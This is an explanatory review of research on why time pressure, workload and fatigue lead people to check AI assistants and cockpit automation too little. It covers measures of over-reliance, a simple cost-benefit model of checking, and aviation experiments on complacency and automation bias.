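# Time pressure, workload and fatigue as causes of unsafe reliance on AI assistants

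## What unsafe delegation is and how it is measured

Unsafe delegation means handing a task or judgement to an AI system with less checking than the likely harm of an error warrants. Even people who know that the system makes mistakes do this. One common explanation is that they are short of time, have too much else to do, or are tired. Researchers studied over-reliance on automated aids in aviation and process control long before chatbots existed.

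Suppose a doctor has three minutes between two patients, and a third has written to ask whether to keep taking a blood-pressure tablet that causes dizziness. An AI assistant has drafted a polite, well-organised reply telling the patient to continue at the usual dose, but the draft doesn't account for a note from last week in which a colleague halved the dose. The doctor skims the reply and sends it.

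The patient is invented, but faults like these are common in AI drafts. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors, in which AI drafts often relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch before sending. Most clinicians do not accept the drafts without checking them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system, found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in real-world pilots needed editing. Neither finding shows how carefully rushed clinicians read the drafts they send.

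### Time pressure, workload and fatigue

The doctor in the example is under time pressure, which means having less time than the task needs when done with normal care. Time pressure can come from a fixed limit or a felt deadline. Workload is the attention and effort that all of a person's current tasks demand. With a nurse at the door and a phone ringing, the doctor would have a high workload even with the whole afternoon free for the inbox. Fatigue is reduced capacity from sleep loss, long waking hours or long work on one task. A tired doctor on a quiet ward at five in the morning can misread a message even if it is the only one to answer and there is an hour to do it.

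Writers often group these conditions together. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, for instance, lists high workload, task complexity and time constraints in one sentence as factors that make people more likely to over-accept computer advice. There is some basis for this grouping. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe theories in which a deadline causes harm by adding to mental load.

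Experimenters create time pressure, workload and fatigue in different ways, and a result for one may not hold for another. They create time pressure by giving people less time, and raise workload by adding tasks, information or interruptions. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students patient scenarios containing either 6 or 17 pieces of clinical information, and interrupted some of the simpler scenarios with a dose calculation. To study fatigue, experimenters keep people awake, or test them late in a shift or a long session. The remedies also differ, since ten more minutes would help a hurried doctor but might do very little for a sleepless one.

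A countdown does not guarantee time pressure. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two plans for sending out uninhabited vehicles, one of which an automated aid recommended. They had up to 25 seconds per decision, but their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so the limit probably hurried few of them. The researchers measured workload separately, by asking students to rate it from 1 to 10 after each decision. When two deadline studies disagree, it helps to compare how long their participants would have taken without a limit.

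### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

Automation bias is following automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as the doctor did in sending the reply. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not report it. If the patient had also mentioned chest pain and the draft had left it out, a doctor working from the draft alone would have missed it.

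Lyell and colleagues designed their prescribing task to measure both errors. Every scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In the faulty-software condition, the program gave no warning about the dangerous drug and raised a false alert against a safe one. Students who prescribed the dangerous drug made an omission error, and students who left out the safe one made a commission error. As a control, the students also worked through some scenarios without software. They missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of the unaided scenarios and in 77.8% of those with faulty software. Only the difference of about 29 percentage points can be attributed to the software, because students make the other mistakes without it.

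Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. It is a habit that spans many outputs, so a doctor can be complacent for months before a bad draft exposes it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, and offers a single account of both.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also includes inappropriate delegation in its definition, and classes overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. The distinction is especially useful for studying people under pressure, who have reason to rely on a system to save time and reduce workload, whatever they think of it. A doctor with a full waiting room may send AI drafts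 despite distrusting them, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance.

Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, overlaps with unsafe delegation but is not the same. A doctor who sends a draft without reading it has not overrelied if the draft is correct, but has still delegated unsafely if such drafts are often wrong and the errors dangerous. A doctor who checks the record properly and misses a subtle mistake has overrelied despite taking reasonable care. Experiments mostly count accepted errors because those are easy to see. Whether people checked enough is harder to judge, because that depends on the stakes and a simulated task puts no patient at risk.

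Relying more on an AI assistant is not by itself unsafe. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results. The prescribing experiment shows how much a good aid can help. With correctly working alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios, against 49.1% unaided. For a person with too little time to do the work properly, relying more on a good aid may well be the best choice.

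*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to accept or reject it accordingly. This ability, called discrimination, is distinct from a general readiness to agree.

### Counting errors and changes of mind

The simplest measure is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. The experimenter must know which outputs are wrong, and so usually plants the errors. This measure does not show whether the person would have made the same mistake alone.

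Negative consultations deal with that problem. A negative consultation is a case in which a person's correct first judgement changes to a wrong one after the person sees wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues use this count in an experiment with pathologists. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for a related pair of ratios, both confined to cases where the first answer and the advice disagree:

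- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays with the right answer. If there are 20 such cases and the person holds firm in 15, the ratio is 0.75, and the other 5 are negative consultations.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.

Someone who rarely accepts the AI's advice scores high on self-reliance and low on AI reliance, and someone who accepts nearly all of it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

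These measures need an answer given before the advice appeared, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. This is a problem for studying hurried users, because committing to an answer makes people think before they see the advice, which a doctor with a finished draft on the screen does not do. Experiments of this design may therefore understate how much people accept unexamined in ordinary use. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the unaided judgements two weeks before the aided ones.

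### Discrimination and readiness to agree

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates discrimination from readiness to agree. It starts from two proportions: H, the share of right outputs that the person accepts, and F, the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. The function z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Then:

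d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a d′ of zero means they accept both equally often. The second quantity, c, is response bias, and a negative value means the person leans towards agreeing.

Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants became more willing to agree with an aid without becoming measurably worse at telling good advice from bad. For some participants, the aid labelled its advice as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "highly" rather than "somewhat" confident, they accepted right advice more often (91% versus 87%) and rejected wrong advice less often (64% versus 74%). Sensitivity (d′) was 1.80 rather than 1.87, a difference within chance, while c was −0.53 rather than −0.23, which reflects the greater willingness to agree.

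A deadline could lower d′, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, or shift c, the threshold for accepting advice, towards acceptance. In both cases, people would accept more wrong advice. If hurry lowers d′, people need output that they can check faster. If it only shifts c, a stern warning might shift it back, but people would then also reject more right advice.

### Weight of advice

Many judgements are numbers, such as a dose or a percentage, and people can follow advice part of the way. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves in the final estimate:

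weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 20, and settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = −10 / −20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The figure measures how far people moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. If the true value was 20, the move to 30 halved the error, but if it was 40, the move made a correct estimate wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. They also cite work finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 under a deadline could therefore be an improvement.

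The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. If the person in the example had reacted against the advice and ended at 60, the weight would be −1. Researchers often set such negative values to 0, which hides the reaction.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The most tempting measure is how often people agree with the system, because any company can calculate it from its logs. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 outputs are right. An unhurried user accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, while a hurried user accepts all 100.

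| | Unhurried user | Hurried user |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 88 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement | 96% | 100% |
| Acceptance of errors | 80% | 100% |

Agreement rises by only 4 points, but acceptance of errors rises from 80% to 100%, so users no longer catch any errors. Agreement becomes a less sensitive measure of this change as the assistant improves. If 99 outputs in 100 are right, a user who catches every error and a user who catches none differ in agreement by only one point.

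Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report, is no better a measure here. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer and rejecting a right one gives a wrong answer. Both users then finish with 90 correct results, because the unhurried user caught two errors but also rejected two good outputs. Whether catching those errors was worth losing the good outputs depends on how much harm each mistake does, and it plainly was worthwhile for the wrong dose in the doctor's reply.

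Even d′ can mislead when there are many more outputs of one kind than the other. The unhurried user's d′ is about 1.17. The hurried user's acceptance rates are both 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers apply a correction. Tatasciore and colleagues replace 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of outputs of that kind. This gives the hurried user a d′ of about 0.89, although someone who accepts everything has shown no discrimination. The 0.89 arises only because the correction is applied to 90 outputs of one kind and 10 of the other. Experimenters can reduce the problem by making the aid fail often (the vehicle-planning aid was wrong on a quarter of trials), but people may watch such an aid more closely than one that rarely fails.

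Unsafe reliance is also hard to measure in free text, because a drafted reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Studies of patient messages therefore often measure edit distance, the amount of text that the clinician changed, but a small edit distance can mean either that the draft was good or that the clinician didn't read it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking what people adopt over a whole work session, and planting errors while recording whether people verify anything. Records of checking can still miss unsafe reliance. Lyell and colleagues point to studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and followed the wrong advice anyway.

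## Why people check less when time is short

Checking an AI assistant's output takes time, and it helps only if the output is wrong and the check finds the error. Skipping a check may therefore be a sensible choice. The inequality below is an illustrative model of that choice, not a published finding, and people do not actually do this arithmetic when deciding whether to check.

### Checking as a choice

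The model has six quantities:

- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- d is the share of errors that a check catches.
- L is the loss from an error, measured here in minutes.
- s is the share of that loss that the user bears.
- t is the number of minutes a check takes.
- λ is the value of a minute to the user, set at 1 for an ordinary minute.

A self-interested user checks when

p · d · L · s > λ · t

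The left side is the loss the user can expect to avoid by checking, and the right side is the value of using that time for other things.

Suppose that one output in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05), a check catches 60% of errors (d = 0.6), an uncaught error loses 600 minutes, all of them the user's (s = 1), and a check takes 10 minutes. Checking saves the user an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 600 × 1 = 18 minutes, which is more than the 10 it takes, so the user checks. If a deadline doubles λ, those 10 minutes count as 20, and the user skips the check even though the output is just as likely to be wrong.

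If there is no deadline but half of the loss falls on somebody else (s = 0.5), the benefit to the user drops to 9 minutes. The check takes 10, so the user again skips it, even though it would save 18 minutes in total. Skipping it makes sense for the user but is unsafe once the other person's loss is counted. The doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply is in roughly this position, because the patient who takes the wrong dose suffers most of the harm. Conscience and the fear of a complaint raise s, but probably not to 1.

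Whether it is unsafe to skip checking an assistant's work under a deadline depends partly on the reason for the deadline. If a minute is worth twice as much as usual because another patient is getting worse, skipping the check is right for everyone. If the deadline is only a manager's target, the minute may be worth twice as much only to the user, and skipping the check is a net loss.

High workload also raises λ, because each minute of checking leaves one less for other tasks. Fatigue probably affects the other terms more than λ, because a tired person may take longer to do the same check or catch fewer errors with it.

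Users also have to guess p, the probability that an output is wrong. If the user in the example believes that only 2% of outputs are wrong, the expected benefit of checking is 7.2 minutes, and the user skips the check even without a deadline. If the error rate really does fall to 2%, the user also stops checking, so errors become rarer but the user no longer catches any of them.

Checks can also be weak. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still accepted wrong answers from a chatbot, and some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Those repeat questions probably had almost no chance of catching an error, however much time participants spent on them.

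### Evidence that people weigh the cost

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a fuller model of the same kind. Their worker has no biases and chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. The best choice is always one of three: doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. The gain from delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so the worker hands over everything or nothing, and a small change in skill can change which option is best. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does, so some workers rationally skip checks that the employer would want. A better AI can make this worse by leading people who are poor at checking to stop doing the work themselves.

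*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a similar threshold for readers of AI-written papers, but adds a third option, ignoring the paper. Once checking takes enough effort, readers either trust the paper or ignore it. Hurried users of an assistant sometimes have the third option too. The doctor, for example, could leave the message until the evening.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how real data would fit their model with the records of one clinician diagnosing 38 cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. They infer from this that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case than when working alone. Results from one clinician can't be generalized, and the inference assumes that the model is right, but the example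 suggests that d can be far below the 0.6 used above.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that people respond to effort and reward. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers paid more for correct answers, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong ones. Explanations of the AI's answer made no difference in easy mazes, which took little effort to solve anyway. They reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more.

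These results match the model's predictions about the stakes and the effort of checking. They do not test λ, because the researchers varied difficulty, explanations and pay but not the time available.

*When time is money* reports two experiments on choices in which delay had a cost, and finds that people mostly adapted well. However, when delay was costly, participants who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort. An employer who simply tells hurried staff to check everything may therefore get worse results overall, because the delay can lose more than the extra care gains.

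### How people adapt to a deadline

The inequality covers only checking or not checking, but people under a deadline have other ways to save time. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied three: working faster, filtering (looking only at the most important information) and switching to a simpler strategy.

The researchers began with a computer simulation of ten ways to choose between options. The most thorough rule weighed every attribute of every option. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, discarded the options that fell short on the most important attribute, then on the next, until one was left. The researchers scored each rule by how much of the possible improvement over random choice it achieved, and simulated time pressure by limiting the number of mental steps allowed. Under the tightest limit, the thorough rule's score fell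 from 1.0 to about 0.2 in one type of problem, because it ran out of steps before looking at all the options. The elimination rule's score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. A person with very little time can therefore make better choices by being less thorough.

Next, 16 students chose between gambles on a screen that hid each number until they moved the cursor to it. Without a limit they spent an average of 25.7 seconds looking at the numbers, so a 15-second limit put them under real pressure. With the limit, they:

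- opened 16.7 boxes per decision instead of 35.0,
- spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67,
- and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%).

They also shifted towards comparing options one attribute at a time, as the elimination rule does, but this shift was small and just missed statistical significance. Their choices were worse under the time limit at first, but by the second half of the session they were about as good as those made without a limit.

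With a 25-second limit, ten other students worked faster and perhaps filtered a little, but did not change strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then filter, and switch strategy only when those are not enough. The samples are small for a claim about the order of these responses. The claim also fits poorly with later work reviewed in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016). In that work, people who sped up more tended to filter less, which may mean that each person favoured one method. The review adds two more responses, falling back on habit and ignoring the deadline.

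The model can also include filtering. Suppose the user in the first example can also spend 3 minutes checking the dose and the patient's allergies, and that this catches 30% of errors. The benefit of this check is 0.05 × 0.3 × 600 = 9 minutes. The table gives the net benefit of each option when the user bears the whole loss.

| | Ordinary minute (λ = 1) | Deadline (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full check, 10 minutes | 8 | −2 |
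| Short check, 3 minutes | 6 | 3 |
| No check | 0 | 0 |

Under the deadline, this user still checks the AI's output, but does the short check instead of the full one. If the AI's errors are mostly wrong doses, the short check catches nearly as many as the full one would, but it misses every mistake in the patient's history.

Some of the harm may come from reduced capacity rather than choice. Zakay and Wooler (1984), cited by Payne and colleagues, found that people under time pressure were less likely to pick the option that scored best on their own values. Maule and Summers describe two common explanations, that stress distracts people and that keeping track of the time uses up attention. Stress alone is probably not enough to impair decisions. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, an article from the University of Melbourne, describes an experiment in which 42 people made decisions under the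 kind of stress that precedes a job interview. The stress had little or no effect on decision quality until the researchers added time pressure.

Time pressure does not always make judgement worse. Maule and Summers cite experiments in which time pressure made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded and less drawn to an option just because it was a compromise.

### Fast and slow thinking

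A popular explanation of overreliance is the dual-process account, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). On this account, people using System 1 accept a wrong AI answer because it looks plausible at first glance. They could catch the error with System 2, but a deadline makes them decide before they have had time to use it. If the account is right, making people stop and think should reduce overreliance.

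Wim De Neys and other psychologists dispute the idea that fast thinking causes errors and slow thinking corrects them. They argue that people often reach the right answer by intuition, as when an experienced pharmacist may see at once that a dose is wrong. Slow thinking also does little for people who lack the knowledge to spot the error. A user who knows nothing about a drug could study the draft for ten minutes and still approve it.

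Vasconcelos and colleagues make a different objection. Paying people more reduced overreliance, which should not have happened if overreliance were an unavoidable product of how the mind works. They argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. This counts against treating overreliance as a fixed flaw, and it suggests that making checks easier can work as well as making people slow down. It does not refute the dual-process account, because money could be what prompts people to use System 2.

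### When accepting more advice is right

People in a hurry should follow an aid more often if it is more accurate than they are when rushed. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases, and a person working alone is right in 90% with enough time and 65% in a rush. Always following the aid lowers the person's accuracy by 10 percentage points when there is enough time, but raises it by 15 in a rush. An experimenter who measured only how often this person accepted wrong advice would see an increase under a deadline and miss the gain in accuracy.

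This argument has limits. The aid may be better on average but worse on the case at hand, and Huang and colleagues cite studies in which workers relied on AI more for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. For blind acceptance to make sense, it must also give better results than a quick check, not just than working unaided. Even if the aid makes fewer errors, those errors may be more dangerous.

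Huang and colleagues also add a time limit to their model. Some workers who would otherwise have done the task by hand no longer have time to, and because they are poor at checking, they delegate without checking. In the model, this lowers quality compared with careful manual work, which the time limit rules out for these workers. If the alternative is rushed manual work, delegation may do less harm, and whoever set the time limit is at fault.

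### Two rival predictions

Explanations of hurried behaviour differ on whether a deadline changes people's readiness to agree with the aid (c) or their discrimination (d′). If hurried people adopt a simple rule such as "follow the aid unless something is obviously wrong", they should become more ready to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. If they take in too little to judge the output, as the accounts based on lost attention and interrupted thinking imply, their discrimination should fall.

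Being readier to agree and being worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones have different effects on how often people accept right outputs. Suppose an unhurried user accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The second row below changes only readiness to agree (c, from −0.38 to −0.80), and the third changes only discrimination (d′, from 1.81 to 0.60).

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
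|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 30% |
| Hurried, readier to agree | 96% | 46% |
| Hurried, less able to tell | 75% | 53% |

A deadline could have both effects at once. An experiment that gives people only wrong advice cannot separate them, because it does not show how people treat correct advice.

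## Monitoring automation while doing several tasks: evidence from aviation

An airline pilot on approach has to control the aircraft, watch its speed and height, answer air traffic control and run through checklists. Pilots cannot read two displays at once, so they glance at each in turn, looking more often at those that change quickly or need action. They have little reason to check automation that nearly always works, so that check is easy to skip when they are busy with other tasks.

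AeroSafety World (2010) gives an example from Hemant Bhana's survey of pilots at a US airline. A controller changes the runway late, and the pilots reprogram the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. While doing so, they miss a change in the descent mode. The survey relies on pilots' own reports, so it can show that such lapses happen but not how often the extra work causes them.

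The earlier inequality covers a single check. A pilot who monitors a display has to decide how long to leave between glances, and a simplified model shows what that depends on. Let T be the minutes between glances, g the minutes a glance takes and λ the value of a minute to the pilot's other tasks. Let r be the number of failures per minute, and K the loss for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two glances, so:

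average cost per minute = λg / T + rKT / 2

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the cost of noticing late. The total is lowest when

T = √(2λg / rK)

Suppose a glance takes two seconds, the automation fails once an hour, and each minute a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing four ordinary minutes of work. The best interval between glances is then one minute. If the pilot gets busier and λ rises to 4, the best interval becomes two minutes. If the automation then improves and fails once in four hours, it becomes four minutes. A busy pilot with reliable automation will therefore notice failures later, even when checking at the best interval.

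### The first multitask experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that monitoring suffers in this way. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

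For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than those with an alternating rate. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

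The single-task result is the best evidence here that workload matters. People had no trouble seeing the failures when they had nothing else to do, so neither a poor display nor automation alone explains the misses. However, the comparison is between two extremes, so it doesn't show how much one more task would affect someone who is already busy.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people doing the same tasks with and without an aid. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

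Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

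| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Every student in this experiment had several tasks to do, so it measures the effect of the aid, not of workload. Students who found the task less difficult tended to follow more of the wrong instructions, which hints that overload was not the main cause. But this is only a correlation, and the task may have felt easier to those students because they followed the aid without checking it.

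### Professional pilots and crews

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts too, and that simple practice does not cure it. This makes it less likely that the students tested with a joystick were complacent only because they lacked a pilot's habits of checking.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens, fly simulated flights in which the automation gave them chances to make errors of omission and commission. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. In the earlier inequality, feeling accountable raises s, the share of the loss that the person expects to bear. It is also possible that careful people both feel accountable and check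 more. The experiment varied accountability, not workload, so it doesn't show whether busier pilots would have checked less.

In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second crew member reduces errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other helped to watch for events while working through a set of multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors than the students working alone, perhaps partly because the multiplication kept the second person busy too. Over the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Skitka also mentions a companion study at NASA in which professional crews showed automation bias, but that study did not compare them with pilots working alone.

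The same experiment tried three kinds of training. Students who were told about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably improve results, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of the training reduced omissions. The 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore too strong if it means that training has no effect. But even the group with the most effective training followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

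Monitoring also fails on real flights. Researchers observed 60 flights and recorded 899 deviations, 391 of them in monitoring, according to an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation. The counts do not separate busy flights from quiet ones. On one flight, the first officer left out a step in setting the cabin pressurisation. The pilots then missed the error while completing two checklists that both included the relevant panel. That incident involved a manual setting, not an automated recommendation, but it shows that a crew can carry out a check without looking closely enough to catch an error.

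### Icing and time pressure

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the pilot may have little time to respond. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied how 27 pilots handled icing with or without an automated aid. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the pilot to choose a response. The other nine had a command display, which showed them what to do.

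Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report that the aid's information was right 70% of the time, and that the frequency of stalls was 30% without the aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

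If these stall rates apply evenly across the icing encounters, pilots with an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39% of them, compared with 30% without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. A pilot could thus be worse off with an aid that is usually right, because bad advice raised the stall rate much more than good advice lowered it.

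Inaccurate information was most harmful when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A likely reason is that a command lets the pilot skip the diagnosis, the step where they might notice that the evidence does not fit. Bragg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a command display may be preferable when the pilot has to act at once, but favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous.

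In this experiment, Sarter and Schroeder varied the accuracy of the aid, the familiarity and timing of the icing, and the use of the autopilot. They did not vary time pressure, although the phrase appears in the paper's title. All the pilots had to act quickly, and without a comparison group that had plenty of time, the experiment can't show how much the hurry contributed to the stalls.

Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested time pressure directly. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios, and the pilots called up information until they could diagnose the problem and decide what to do. Under time pressure, the pilots looked at much less information and made less accurate diagnoses. Time pressure did more harm when some of the information conflicted, which is when a thorough search is most useful.

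It made no difference whether the first piece of information came from an automated system or another source. Hurried pilots apparently searched less in general and did not trust the automation more than other sources. This fits better with the prediction that a deadline makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong than with the prediction that it makes them more willing to agree with a machine. The study does not cleanly test the two predictions, because the researchers measured search and diagnosis, not how often pilots accepted right and wrong advice.

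The pilots' confidence was also a poor guide to when they should check. It was unrelated to whether they were right, and pilots who had looked at less information tended to be more confident.

### What makes aviators use automation

In the experiments described so far, the automation was either present or absent. Two recent studies from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory examined how aviators come to hand over a task to automation.

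Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled tracking, communications, resource management and system monitoring at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt offered it when their performance on a task dropped below a threshold.

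Using automation for 10% more of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept watching the automation, which is itself work. The students in Skitka's study likewise found the tasks just as difficult with the aid as without it. If supervising an aid takes as much effort as the aid saves, it may improve results without freeing its user to check more.

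When the aviators chose for themselves whether to use automation, their choice depended mainly on the kind of task. They switched it on for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. However, they were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a high workload. Their workload ratings averaged 20.78 when they accepted and 15.85 when they did not.

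This is the most direct link between workload and delegation in these studies, but it is a correlation. Prompts appeared when performance was slipping, so a difficult moment could have produced both a high rating and a good reason to accept help. Taking on and supervising automation may also have raised the ratings. The researchers varied the order of easy and hard periods, which had no significant effect on how much the aviators used automation.

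Reliability had no significant effect either. The aviators used automation that was right 70% of the time about as much as automation that was right 90% of the time. Ranes and colleagues think they may have regarded both as good enough. That could be reasonable for someone handling four tasks, because a task may go better with fairly good automation than with nobody doing it. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference. The study defines reliance as the time that automation was switched on, so it does not show whether they caught its errors. Their answers to trust questionnaires also did not predict how much they used it.

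The other Army study was about adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the operator's state. The system estimates workload from signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the difficulty of the current tasks. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system takes over a task or offers to. The aim is to relieve an overloaded pilot without leaving an underloaded one bored and inattentive.

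In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two features of adaptive automation with 24 Army aviators. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why (transparent) or did not (opaque), and the handover of a task was either voluntary or forced. Each aviator worked under all four combinations.

Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it, and the aviators monitored the other systems less well. Aviators with opaque displays also understood the situation better. An explanation meant to make automation easier to check can therefore make monitoring worse if the pilot is too busy to read it. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such explanations only on demand or in particular phases of a flight.

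Voluntary handovers had clearer benefits. Aviators who chose when to hand over a task understood better what was going on, and the time they spent using and watching the automation was better matched to the situation. The first study's results on prompts suggest a limit to these benefits. If aviators accept more prompts when they are busy, they are likely to think least about whether to consent when an adaptive system prompts them most often.

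### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Neville Moray and other engineering psychologists objected to the word "complacency" because it suggests that the operator is at fault, when often the operator is dividing attention sensibly. A pilot who watched reliable automation constantly would neglect tasks that needed more care. Even an operator who checked every display at the best possible rate would miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that the operator checked too rarely.

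The sampling model supports this objection. Someone who looks at a gauge once a minute will miss five out of six faults that clear after ten seconds, even if one minute is the best interval. The gauges in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds. The students with the aid also got more events right in total, so relying on it was a good strategy if every event mattered equally. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. The aid would have done net harm only if a mistake where it failed was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake where it was right.

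Defenders of the term can reply that the students do not seem to have used the saved attention for anything. They tracked no better than students without the aid and reported just as much effort. They also thought the aid's instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People who expect nearly one instruction in five to be wrong have a strong reason to glance at a gauge on the same screen.

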